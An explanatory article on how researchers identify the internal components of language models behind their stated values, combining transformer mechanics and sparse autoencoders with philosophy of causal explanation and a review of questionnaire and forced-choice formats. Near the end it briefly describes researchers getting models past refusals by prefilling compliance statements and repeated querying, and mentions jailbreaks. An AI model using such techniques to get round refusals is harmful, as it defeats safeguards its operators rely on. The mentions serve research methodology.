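# Which internal components of a language model explain its stated values, and how causal relevance is tested

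## How a language model comes to state a value

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Users ask them whether a lie was justified or which job to take, and researchers give them value questionnaires meant for people. The values a model expresses in its replies are its stated values, whether or not it acts on them. Several research groups have looked inside the networks for the parts responsible for these values and have reported moral neurons, value directions and moral circuits. To judge these reports, a reader needs to know what these parts are and how they work together to produce an answer.

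*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses the example "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong" as the next word, and that preference is the simplest form of a stated value. The model produces longer replies in the same way, by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running again.

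### From the prompt to the verdict

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. From then on it holds one such vector at every token position. This running vector is the residual stream, also called the hidden state, and each layer changes it only by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for layer l, which in short form is:

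`h_l = h_(l-1) + attention_l + MLP_l`

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, attention_l is what the layer's attention heads add, and MLP_l is what its feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron, adds. The MLP works on the hidden state after the heads have made their addition, so its output depends on theirs. Applying the update from the first layer to the last (layer L) gives:

`h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + ... + (attention_L + MLP_L)`

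The final hidden state is thus the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. For a fixed input, this step does little more than reweight the terms.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights, which sum to one, over that position and the earlier ones. It then passes the hidden states at those positions through a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. The parameters that produce the weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the learned matrix determines what it copies.

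In the theft example, the model predicts the next word from the last position, which holds "morally". The vector there initially contains no information about stealing or a dying child, because those words come earlier in the prompt. MLPs process each position separately, so the theft and the child can affect the verdict only through attention heads. This helps explain why searches for moral components find heads.

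An MLP consists of many neurons. Each neuron has an input vector, w_in, and an output vector, w_out, both fixed once training ends. The neuron takes the dot product of the (normalised) hidden state x with its input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, a. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that the block's whole output is then a sum with one term per neuron:

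`MLP(x) = a_1 w_out,1 + a_2 w_out,2 + ... + a_n w_out,n, where a_i = σ(x · w_in,i)`

The prompt changes a neuron's activation but not its output vector, so the neuron can only move the hidden state along a single line, by a larger or smaller amount. Some newer models, including Llama 3, compute the activation with an extra multiplication, but the result is still a sum of output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

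After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison is a dot product and yields a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. That total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two candidate words. Writing u for a word's learned vector, and treating each word as one token:

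`log( P(justified) / P(wrong) ) = h_L · (u_justified − u_wrong)`

If the right-hand side equals 1, "justified" is about 2.7 times as probable as "wrong". Since h_L is a sum, the right-hand side is also a sum, with a separate term for every head and neuron in the network. A head whose output at the last position points along u_justified − u_wrong directly raises the odds of "justified".

However, a component's direct contribution can badly understate its effect. A head in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. Its direct contribution may be close to zero even though later components use its output to determine the verdict.

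### The parts that could be responsible

In this research, "component" can mean a part of the network as its designers built it or a mathematical object that researchers construct from the network's activations.

| Component | What it is | Origin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit of an MLP, with a single number as its activation at each position | Part of the network | Often responds to several unrelated things |
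| Attention head | One unit of an attention block, which adds a vector to the stream | Part of the network | Its output has many dimensions and usually serves several functions |
| Direction | A vector in the space of hidden states, proposed to stand for a concept | Researchers compute it from examples | There are infinitely many, and the network may not use the one they find |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature | One of a large learned set of vectors, a few of which sum to roughly the hidden state | A second, smaller network learns it | Whatever the approximation misses is invisible |
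| Circuit | A set of components together with the connections between them | Researchers select it for one task | Often incomplete |

Papers define "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the units inside an MLP, while Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it for any single coordinate of a layer's output. They also describe a trade-off between the kinds of component in the table. A model has a limited number of heads and neurons, so an experimenter can often test them one by one, and they are certainly part of the computation. Directions are often easier to interpret, but finding one requires a fitting procedure, which can pick up something the model does not use.

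Research on directions in a model's hidden states relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of those states. The dot product of φ with a hidden state h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should make the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) look for such a direction, or "value vector", for each of ten human values, and for "value neurons", whose output vectors lie partly along the value vectors. Barez and colleagues consider the linear hypothesis a useful approximation with known exceptions. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

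A sparse autoencoder finds directions in bulk. It encodes a hidden state h as a list of non-negative numbers z, much longer than h, and then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned vectors with the numbers in z as weights. In the standard version, training minimises the following quantity, where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state:

`||h − ĥ||² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + ...)`

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises activity, so that only a few entries of z differ from zero on any one token. λ sets the strength of the penalty. This procedure uses no moral labels. A person or another model adds names such as "moral judgment" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active and describing what they have in common. Liga and colleagues therefore treat an SAE feature as a coordinate of an approximation, not as an established concept.

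### Why a single neuron often serves several functions

Interpretability researchers have mostly found neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, rather than neurons that each stand for a single concept such as honesty or loyalty. They call this property polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

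*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through cases small enough to check by hand. In one, three concepts share two neurons. The concepts can have the directions (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the two neurons hold (0, 1). The dot product of that state with the first direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero therefore recovers the right concept, and it works equally well when either of the other concepts is present alone.

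The second neuron, however, is active for all three concepts, and an activation of −0.5 doesn't show which of two is present. The arrangement is also less accurate, because if all three concepts occur together at equal strength, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none occurs. It is useful only when concepts rarely occur together, which is plausible for most things that text can be about.

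*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated such arrangements, including triangles and pentagons, in very small trained networks, but left open how far they carry over to real ones. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. For example, two concepts can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap.

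Shared vocabulary may also explain why one neuron responds to different concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) examines neurons that are active for both the financial and the river sense of "bank", and attributes most of the overlap to the shared word form rather than to concepts being compressed into the same neurons. Many moral words, such as "right", "good" and "fair", also have several meanings, so researchers looking for value neurons could mistake a response to the word for a response to the value.

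Whatever the cause, a neuron that is highly active on the theft prompt may be responding to something other than the theft, and changing it will probably change other behaviour too.

### Two lists of values from psychology

Researchers looking for the component behind a value first need a list of values, and two lists from psychology recur in the experiments. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action, hold across situations and differ in relative importance. Schwartz's theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone).

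The ten basic values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. They fall into four higher-order groups. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* later divided the same circle into 19 values.

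Han and colleagues chose this theory because it is empirically validated and has a comprehensive structure. The circle also predicts how the values relate to each other. If a direction captures power in Schwartz's sense, it should relate differently to achievement, which is next to power on the circle, than to universalism, which is on the opposite side.

Moral foundations theory is narrower and concerns what people approve and condemn. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *Moral Judgment*, traces moral intuitions to a small set of innate psychological systems, on which each culture builds its own virtues. The original version had five: harm/care, fairness/reciprocity, ingroup/loyalty, authority/respect and purity/sanctity. Haidt argued that Democrats in the United States rest their moral arguments mostly on the first two, while social conservatives draw on all five. Later versions add liberty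 or split fairness into equality and proportionality, so studies of "the moral foundations" do not always test the same list.

Under this scheme, when someone steals medicine, care for the child conflicts with fairness to the owner and respect for the law. Under Schwartz's, benevolence conflicts with conformity. Both lists describe people, and experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside a language model is divided in the same way. A researcher labels a neuron "benevolence" because of how the researcher sorted the texts.

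### Active, but responsible?

If a neuron activates strongly on the theft prompt just as the model produces "justified", that is weak evidence that the neuron caused the answer. The final hidden state is a sum over every head and every neuron, and many of them add something on any prompt.

Finding a component that is active on moral prompts and inactive on others would be better evidence, but still ambiguous. Liga and colleagues point out that the theft prompt is about a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component could respond to any of these. One that only detects the word "morally" would be equally active whether or not the model answers "wrong", so its activity could not explain the model's choice of verdict.

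Changing the component and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test, but Mueller and colleagues hold that showing that a component influences the output does not amount to understanding the mechanism. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, the hidden state merely contains some information about the feature. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts how the network will respond to changes that were not used to develop it. Reports of moral neurons and value directions can fall anywhere on that scale. Besides being active when the model answers "justified", what must be true of a head, a neuron or a direction for it to explain that answer?

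## Probabilistic relevance, causal relevance and explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since 1948 about what an explanation has to cite. Their examples were salt, storms and billiard balls, but like someone studying an active neuron, they had to distinguish the factors that an outcome depends on from those that merely accompany it. The best-known accounts replaced one another largely because each counted some irrelevant factors as explanatory.

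### Explanation by laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is an argument, a view philosophers call the covering-law model. The argument's premises contain at least one law of nature and some particular facts, and its conclusion describes the event to be explained. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow from them, but not if the law is removed. For example, a crystal of rock salt turned a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow.

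Hempel later extended his account of explanation to statistical laws. For example, we can explain why John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection by saying that he took penicillin and that almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. In a statistical explanation, the premises only have to make the event highly probable. With either kind of law, someone who knew the premises would have expected the event, and Hempel held that to understand why something happened is to see that it was to be expected.

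Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, listed arguments that meet these conditions but explain nothing. In one, a man regularly takes his wife's birth control pills, every man who does so avoids pregnancy, and so he avoids pregnancy. In another, which Salmon took from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt, all table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, and so the sample dissolves in water. The statistical version has the same fault. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but they clear up just as often without it.

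A defender of Hempel could deny that "all hexed salt dissolves" is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that this reply needs a principled test for what counts as a law, and that no such test is generally accepted. The covering-law model also allows explanations that run in the wrong direction. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

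Both mistakes are easy to make with a language model. Suppose a neuron is active on every prompt about theft and the model calls every theft wrong. These facts fit Hempel's pattern, but the model might give the same verdicts with the neuron switched off. Once the model has written "wrong", its activity at later positions will reflect that word. A researcher could predict the verdict from this activity as reliably as one can calculate a pole's height from its shadow, but the activity did not cause the verdict.

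### Statistical relevance

Salmon concluded that high probability was the wrong requirement. The spell and the pills fail to explain because the outcome is equally probable without them. He proposed that a factor A is relevant to an outcome B, within a class of cases K, if and only if

`P(B | A, K) ≠ P(B | K)`

The left-hand side is the probability of B among the cases in K that have A. If K contains cases both with and without A, the inequality means that B is more or less probable with A than without it. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women, the probability is different with the pills than without them, so the pills are relevant.

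A factor can look relevant merely because K mixes different kinds of case, so Salmon required homogeneous classes. A class is homogeneous for B if no further property divides it into parts with different probabilities of B, not counting properties that one could assign only by already knowing the outcome. To explain why a particular member of K has B, one states the probability of B in K as a whole, divides K into homogeneous parts, gives the probability of B in each, and says which part that member belongs to. Suppose penicillin speeds recovery from streptococcus only if the strain isn't resistant, and nothing else matters. The patients then form two groups, those with a non-resistant strain who took penicillin and everyone else.

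This account doesn't require the outcome to be probable, so the same facts about the strain and the treatment explain why one patient recovered quickly and why another in the same group did not. Salmon accepted this odd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a less awkward reading, on which statistical theories explain the probabilities and not the individual outcomes. This reading suits language models well, because the network computes a probability for "wrong" and a random draw then picks the word. Components can help to explain why the probability of "wrong" was 0.8, but nothing in the network explains why one particular draw produced "justified".

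Symptoms pose a further difficulty. When the reading on a barometer drops suddenly, a storm becomes much more probable, so the barometer is statistically relevant to the storm. Salmon's answer was the idea of screening off, which he borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. C screens off A from B, within K, if and only if

`P(B | A, C, K) = P(B | C, K) ≠ P(B | A, K)`

Once one knows that atmospheric pressure has dropped over a wide area, a drop in the barometer reading adds no information about whether a storm will come. But the pressure is still informative when one already knows the reading, because a barometer can malfunction. The pressure drop therefore screens off the reading, and under Salmon's rule a factor loses its explanatory value when another factor screens it off. Salmon noted that this rule excludes the reading as an explanation of the storm without any separate concept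 of causation.

### A neuron that works like a barometer

An invented example shows how easily a component can be in the barometer's position. Suppose that half of a researcher's prompts contain a cue word C, such as "stole". A neuron N is active with probability 0.9 when the cue word is there and 0.1 when it isn't. The model's verdict V is "wrong" with probability 0.8 when the cue word is there and 0.2 when it isn't. N has no effect on the verdict at all. The cue word influences the verdict through other parts of the network. With 1,000 prompts, the expected numbers are:

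| Prompts | Number | Verdict "wrong" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue word, N active | 450 | 360 | 0.8 |
| Cue word, N inactive | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| No cue word, N active | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| No cue word, N inactive | 450 | 90 | 0.2 |

N is active on 500 prompts, and the model answers "wrong" on 370 of them. It is inactive on the other 500, of which 130 get the answer "wrong". Hence

`P(V | N) = 0.74 and P(V | not N) = 0.26`

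A researcher who recorded only the neuron and the verdict would see a strong correlation and could easily conclude that N is a neuron for moral condemnation. The correlation disappears when we compare rows with the same cue-word status. Whether or not N is active, the probability of "wrong" is 0.8 with the cue word and 0.2 without it. The cue word therefore screens off the neuron from the verdict. The neuron does not screen off the cue word, since the cue word still changes the probability of "wrong" from 0.2 to 0.8 among prompts on which N is active.

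Researchers can make this correction only if they thought to record the cue word. Real prompts also differ in length, tone, topic and many other ways, and any of these could have the same role as the cue word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies in medicine or social science probably never reach truly homogeneous classes, because too many relevant factors go unmeasured.

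With a language model one can reach homogeneity easily, by conditioning on the whole prompt, but then the method breaks down in another way. The prompt fixes every activation in the network. Once one knows the complete prompt x, learning the state of N adds nothing:

`P(V | N, x) = P(V | x)`

The same equation holds for every head, neuron and direction, including the ones that produce the verdict. Salmon's rule would therefore exclude every component from the explanation and leave only the prompt.

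A component is therefore probabilistically relevant to a verdict only across a set of prompts, some of which activate the component while others don't. How relevant it is depends on which prompts the researcher chose, even though the network stays the same. If all of them contain the cue word, the correlation between N and the verdict disappears. If nine in ten contain it, "wrong" has probability 0.79 with N active and 0.5 with N inactive, compared with 0.74 and 0.26 before.

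### Causal processes

Salmon himself gave up the purely statistical account. The same statistical relations can fit too many different causal structures. For example, if barometer readings controlled atmospheric pressure and the pressure caused storms, the pressure would still screen off the reading from the storm. Within a single run of a network, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, so the order of the layers rules out some of these alternatives, but not a common cause.

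He later made the point with an example by Ellis Crasnow. A businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus, reaches her office at nine and makes herself instant coffee. On some days she takes the seven o'clock bus instead, and finds a visiting colleague and freshly brewed coffee. Statistically, taking the early bus looks like the common cause of the colleague's arrival and the fresh coffee. The actual common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before. No physical process leads from her boarding the bus to someone else brewing the coffee.

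Hempel had written that explanations show that events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, preferred to say that they show how events fit into a "causal nexus", a network of causal processes and the interactions between them. In his 1984 account, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays there as the ball flies, whereas a distortion of a shadow normally disappears unless something keeps producing it. Two processes interact when they meet and both are left changed, as when two cars collide and dent each other. Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge.

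Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, objected that this network doesn't separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones. A pool player chalks her cue, strikes the cue ball and sinks the eight ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a spot of blue chalk. The ball carries both across the table, so both are marks in Salmon's sense, and either is enough to make the moving ball a causal process. But only the momentum explains why the eight ball went in. Replacing marks with conserved quantities doesn't solve the problem, because the ball carries several of them, including angular momentum and electric charge. Hitchcock argued that relevance holds between properties, while Salmon's network connects regions of space and time. The network also connects the man to the birth control pills, since he swallows them and his body breaks them down.

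This objection is particularly damaging for explanations of neural networks, where connections are everywhere. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a head's vector stays there until the last layer unless a later component cancels it. But if the vector is at right angles to u_justified − u_wrong and no later component responds to it, it reaches the last layer without changing the odds of the two verdicts, like the chalk on the ball. Tracing a path from a neuron to the output therefore shows only that the neuron could matter.

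In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) conceded that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. He compared his network of processes to a map of a telephone system, which shows the lines and connections but not the messages.

A map of how a model's components connect can still rule out some causes. If a stray bullet shatters a window just before a baseball arrives, the ball never touches the glass, so it didn't cause the break, even though balls like it usually break windows. Similarly, components at positions after the verdict can't have caused it, because a transformer's wiring carries no information from later positions to earlier ones.

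Combining the two requirements may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different causal structures can share the same statistics, and questions whether tracing processes will always distinguish them. The invented neuron could easily pass both tests, because its activity correlates with the verdict and its output vector enters the same residual stream as everything else. Salmon would answer that the correlation disappears in a homogeneous class. That is true, but the researcher still has to find such a class. He also remarked that controlled experiments are often an effective way to test claims of relevance, an idea other philosophers built into the definition of a cause.

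### Interventions

Hitchcock had suggested that a better account might come from the observation that judgments of relevance closely follow judgments about what would have happened otherwise. For example, the salt would have dissolved without the spell, and the eight ball would have gone in without the chalk. He pointed to the philosopher James Woodward, who had argued that an explanation must help to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* concentrates on three of the accounts of causal explanation developed since about 1990: mechanistic explanation, Michael Strevens's kairetic account, and Woodward's interventionism.

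Woodward set out the mature version of interventionism in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In outline, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. A manipulation only counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. It changes the value of X.
2. It overrides the usual causes of X, so that X depends on the manipulation alone.
3. It affects Y only through X.
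4. It is statistically independent of other causes of Y that act by routes bypassing X.

The invented neuron N shows why conditions 3 and 4 matter. Suppose an experimenter deletes the cue word from the prompts that contain it. On those prompts, the probability that N is active falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability of "wrong" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This doesn't show that N affects the verdict, because deleting the word changes the verdict by routes that don't go through N, which violates condition 3. Now suppose the experimenter instead forces N to be active on all the prompts with the cue word and inactive on all the others. "Wrong" then has probability 0.8 when N is active and 0.2 when N is inactive, although N still has no effect on the verdict. This violates condition 4, because whether the experimenter activates N depends on the cue word.

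A proper intervention forces N to be active on every prompt, whatever the prompt contains. Of the 1,000 prompts, the 500 with the cue word then yield 400 verdicts of "wrong" and the 500 without it yield 100. The probability is 0.5. Forcing N to be inactive everywhere gives the same result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable from outside, which makes the contrast easy to state:

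`P(V | N) = 0.74, but P(V | do(N active)) = P(V | do(N inactive)) = 0.5`

Woodward accepted that his definition does not reduce causation to anything simpler, since its conditions themselves use the word "cause". To check whether an intervention on X is clean, one needs to know something about the other causes at work, but not whether X causes Y. Much of that knowledge is available for a neural network because its wiring is known. A researcher who writes a new value into a single neuron can be sure that the change reaches the output only through that neuron. If the researcher instead adds a direction for "honesty" to the hidden state, they can be sure that the change acts through the added vector, but not that it acts only through honesty. If the vector also carries politeness, the intervention affects the output by a route other than honesty.

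A factor can also cause an effect without being correlated with it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two effects were equally large, women on the pill would get thrombosis as often as other women.

A network could contain the same arrangement. In another invented case, a neuron M is active on half the prompts, and whenever it is active it switches on a second neuron, R. With both neurons off, "wrong" has probability 0.5. M alone would raise this to 0.8 and R alone would lower it to 0.2, while the two together leave it at 0.5. Across the prompts, M and the verdict are uncorrelated. Setting M by hand doesn't change the probability either, because R follows. An experimenter can see M's effect by holding R off while switching M on, which raises the probability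 to 0.8. Woodward would call M a contributing cause of the verdict, because changing it makes a difference when the route through R is held fixed, but not a total cause, because changing M alone makes no difference. If switching off a component has no effect, its net effect on those prompts is zero, but it may still be part of the computation.

### Making a difference

Interventionism excludes N but still counts many other components as causes. Almost every neuron in a network could shift the probability of some answer, if only in the sixth decimal place. A complete list of causes would cover most of the model and would not help anyone understand why it called the theft wrong. Salmon's account had a similar problem with gases. A record of every molecule's path would cover all the processes behind a gas's final pressure but omit the important fact that almost any other set of paths would have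 led to the same pressure.

In *Depth* (2008), Strevens proposed a way to discard such detail. He starts with a description of the causal process full enough to guarantee the outcome. He then removes every element that can be removed without breaking the guarantee, and makes the rest as general as possible, so that a precise mass becomes "heavy enough". The elements that remain make a difference to the outcome. Strevens also requires the description to be cohesive, so that it doesn't become general enough to cover unrelated ways of producing the outcome.

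Whether a component belongs in an explanation depends on how one states the fact to be explained, as another set of invented numbers shows. On one prompt, head A adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "wrong" over "justified", neuron B adds 0.5, and everything else together subtracts 0.6. The total is 1.9, so "wrong" is the more probable answer. That result is guaranteed if A adds more than 1 and everything else, now including B, subtracts no more than 1 in total. An explanation of why "wrong" is more probable can therefore leave out B and the exact contribution of A. B has to stay if the fact to be explained is instead that the log-odds are exactly 1.9.

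An interventionist could also choose to explain only which verdict is more probable. Removing neuron B would not change that, since the total would still be 1.4. But interventionism counts B as a cause if any intervention on it would change the outcome. Forcing B to subtract 10 would reverse the verdict, so B counts as a cause even if it never takes such a value in ordinary use. Strevens's procedure instead starts from the values the components actually had.

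Strevens's account also better handles components that back each other up. If two heads each add 2.0 and everything else subtracts 0.5, removing either head alone leaves the verdict unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. For Strevens, each head makes a difference because each belongs to some minimal description that guarantees the verdict. Proportionality concerns how general such descriptions should be, which bears on the choice between single neurons and larger groups. A neuron is also part of the process of answering, and some philosophers treat this as a relation separate from causal relevance, called constitutive relevance.

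### Does relevance describe anything?

Hempel, Salmon, Woodward and Strevens disagree about which relation makes a factor explanatory, but all assume that such a relation exists. Josh Hunt rejects that assumption in *Expressivism about Explanatory Relevance* (2023). Expressivists in ethics hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than reporting a special kind of fact. Hunt extends this view to explanation. On his account, judging that an answer explains something means expressing support for being satisfied by that answer.

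One objection to expressivism is that people can be satisfied by bad explanations. Someone who believes in magic may be content to hear that the salt dissolved because of the spell. But an expressivist can oppose being satisfied by that explanation, even in situations where everyone is satisfied by it. Hunt argues that this is enough to make sense of the ordinary belief that explanations are objective.

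Hunt's view does not change the experimental facts. On any account, forcing N to be active leaves the probability of "wrong" at 0.5, and anyone who says that N controls the verdict is mistaken. The view matters for disputes that remain once these facts are settled. Two researchers may agree on exactly how much each of twelve heads contributes to a verdict, while one regards this as an explanation and the other wants to know what the heads have in common. A follower of Strevens would say that at most one of them is right about what makes the difference, whereas Hunt would say that they differ in attitude about when to stop asking, though each can still give reasons. The descriptive accounts have a practical advantage because they give researchers something definite to test.

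### Which evidence supports which claim

Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability research, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. That result doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

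The same distinctions apply to a component and a moral verdict:

| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is "wrong" more probable on prompts that activate the component? | The component's activity predicts the verdict | Whether the component affects the verdict |
| Intervention | Does setting the component change the probability of "wrong" across the prompts? | The component affects verdicts on prompts like these | Whether it is the only such component, and whether it matters on other prompts |
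| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the verdict have been different with the component inactive? | The component made a difference to this answer | Whether it does so on any other prompt |

The invented neuron N gives a positive result on the first rung and a negative one on the second. Results can also differ between the second rung and the third. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "wrong" by 0.3 on prompts about theft and lowers it by 0.3 on prompts about lying. In an equal mixture of the two, setting the neuron has no average effect, even though it changes the probability on every prompt.

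A researcher can run a model again on the same prompt with the same random draws, change one activation and see whether the answer changes. This comparison is impossible with a patient, who cannot live the same week both with and without a drug. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for counterfactuals about a model's activations. The researcher still has to say what else to hold fixed, as Joshi and colleagues stress. With the cancelling neurons M and R, switching off M changes nothing if R is free to change in response, but changes the verdict's probability if R is kept on.

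Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder. To find out whether the model would have excused the theft if it had cared less about property, one would need to know which change to its activations amounts to caring less. Rerunning the prompt cannot identify that change, and several changes may fit the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability.

They also match common methods to the claims researchers make with them. A low reconstruction error doesn't establish that a sparse autoencoder's vectors correspond to a unique set of concepts. A written description that correctly predicts which new texts will activate a feature is evidence of association only, and the feature may have no effect on the output. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour, that circuit matters for the tested prompts, but another might matter as much.

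Even if changing a component changes a behaviour, the behaviour also may not need that component, since other mechanisms may be able to produce it. For example, if adding a vector makes a model more polite, researchers have not yet shown that the model uses that vector when it is polite without the intervention.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung of the claim's wording. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure comes from a pilot study and depends heavily on how one reads certain verbs. The researchers count "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, for example, whereas many authors use it to mean only that information is present. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings. A statement that a model "encodes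 benevolence" could therefore rest on anything from a correlation across a few hundred prompts to a series of interventions, and a reader has to check the method to find out which.

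## Choosing which value statement to explain

Before looking for a component, a researcher has to decide which of the model's outputs the component should explain. A model can express different values about the same situation depending on the format of the question. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave GLM-4.7 a description of someone's problem and five possible responses. When the model rated the responses one at a time, it rated one about support and financial advice highest. When it compared them in pairs, it chose a different response over each of the other four, whichever was listed first. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. A component that explains the rating may play no part in the pairwise choices or the written answer.

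### What each format measures

Studies of stated values mostly use four formats:

| Format | What the model does | Number that results |
|---|---|---|
| Likert questionnaire | Rates statements or descriptions on a fixed scale | A mean rating for each value |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two options | The share of comparisons an option wins, or a score fitted to all the choices |
| Next-word verdict | Continues a sentence such as "Stealing medicine is morally" | The log-odds of one verdict over another |
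| Free text | Writes an answer or advice | A label for each value, usually from a second model that acts as judge |

The standard questionnaire for Schwartz's values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, follow the usual practice of subtracting the respondent's overall mean:

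`score(v) = mean rating on items about v − mean rating on all items`

This correction affects which components look relevant. A component that adds half a point to every rating leaves all ten corrected scores unchanged, but a researcher looking only at the raw benevolence ratings could mistake it for a benevolence component. The correction also makes the scores depend on one another. If every value had four items and a component lowered each power rating by one point and left the other ratings unchanged, the score for power would fall by 0.9 and each of the other nine would rise by 0.1.

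Questionnaire answers are sensitive to wording. Huang and colleagues had five language models rephrase their instructions, and the result for a value varied across the versions by an average of 9.3% of its mean, compared with 2.5% for choices in realistic scenarios. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) also found that PVQ items contain words that identify the value being measured, so a model can give a socially desirable answer. When they rewrote items to make the purpose less obvious, answers to items about the same value became less consistent. A component that detects questions about benevolence could therefore influence questionnaire answers without affecting the model's advice.

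In a forced choice, the order of the options can decide the answer. Chetvergov and colleagues found a significant effect of position in all 18 model configurations that met their criteria for this test. Ten favoured the option labelled A and eight favoured the option labelled B. Suppose the log-odds of choosing X over Y are d + b when X comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the preference for X and b is the advantage of coming first. Averaging the log-odds over both orders gives d, which removes the bias. If X always came first, a component that favours whichever option comes first would look like part of a preference for X.

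Researchers often turn many such choices into a ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fit a number called a utility to each outcome. The larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher utility. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

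Forcing a model to choose between two values hides any reluctance to take a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values in the abstract. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. Other models refuse to answer. To get valid answers, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) told some models to begin with a statement of compliance, wrote that statement into other models' replies, and repeated a query up to 100 times. This yields the preference a model expresses when it has to answer, which may differ from what a user would see.

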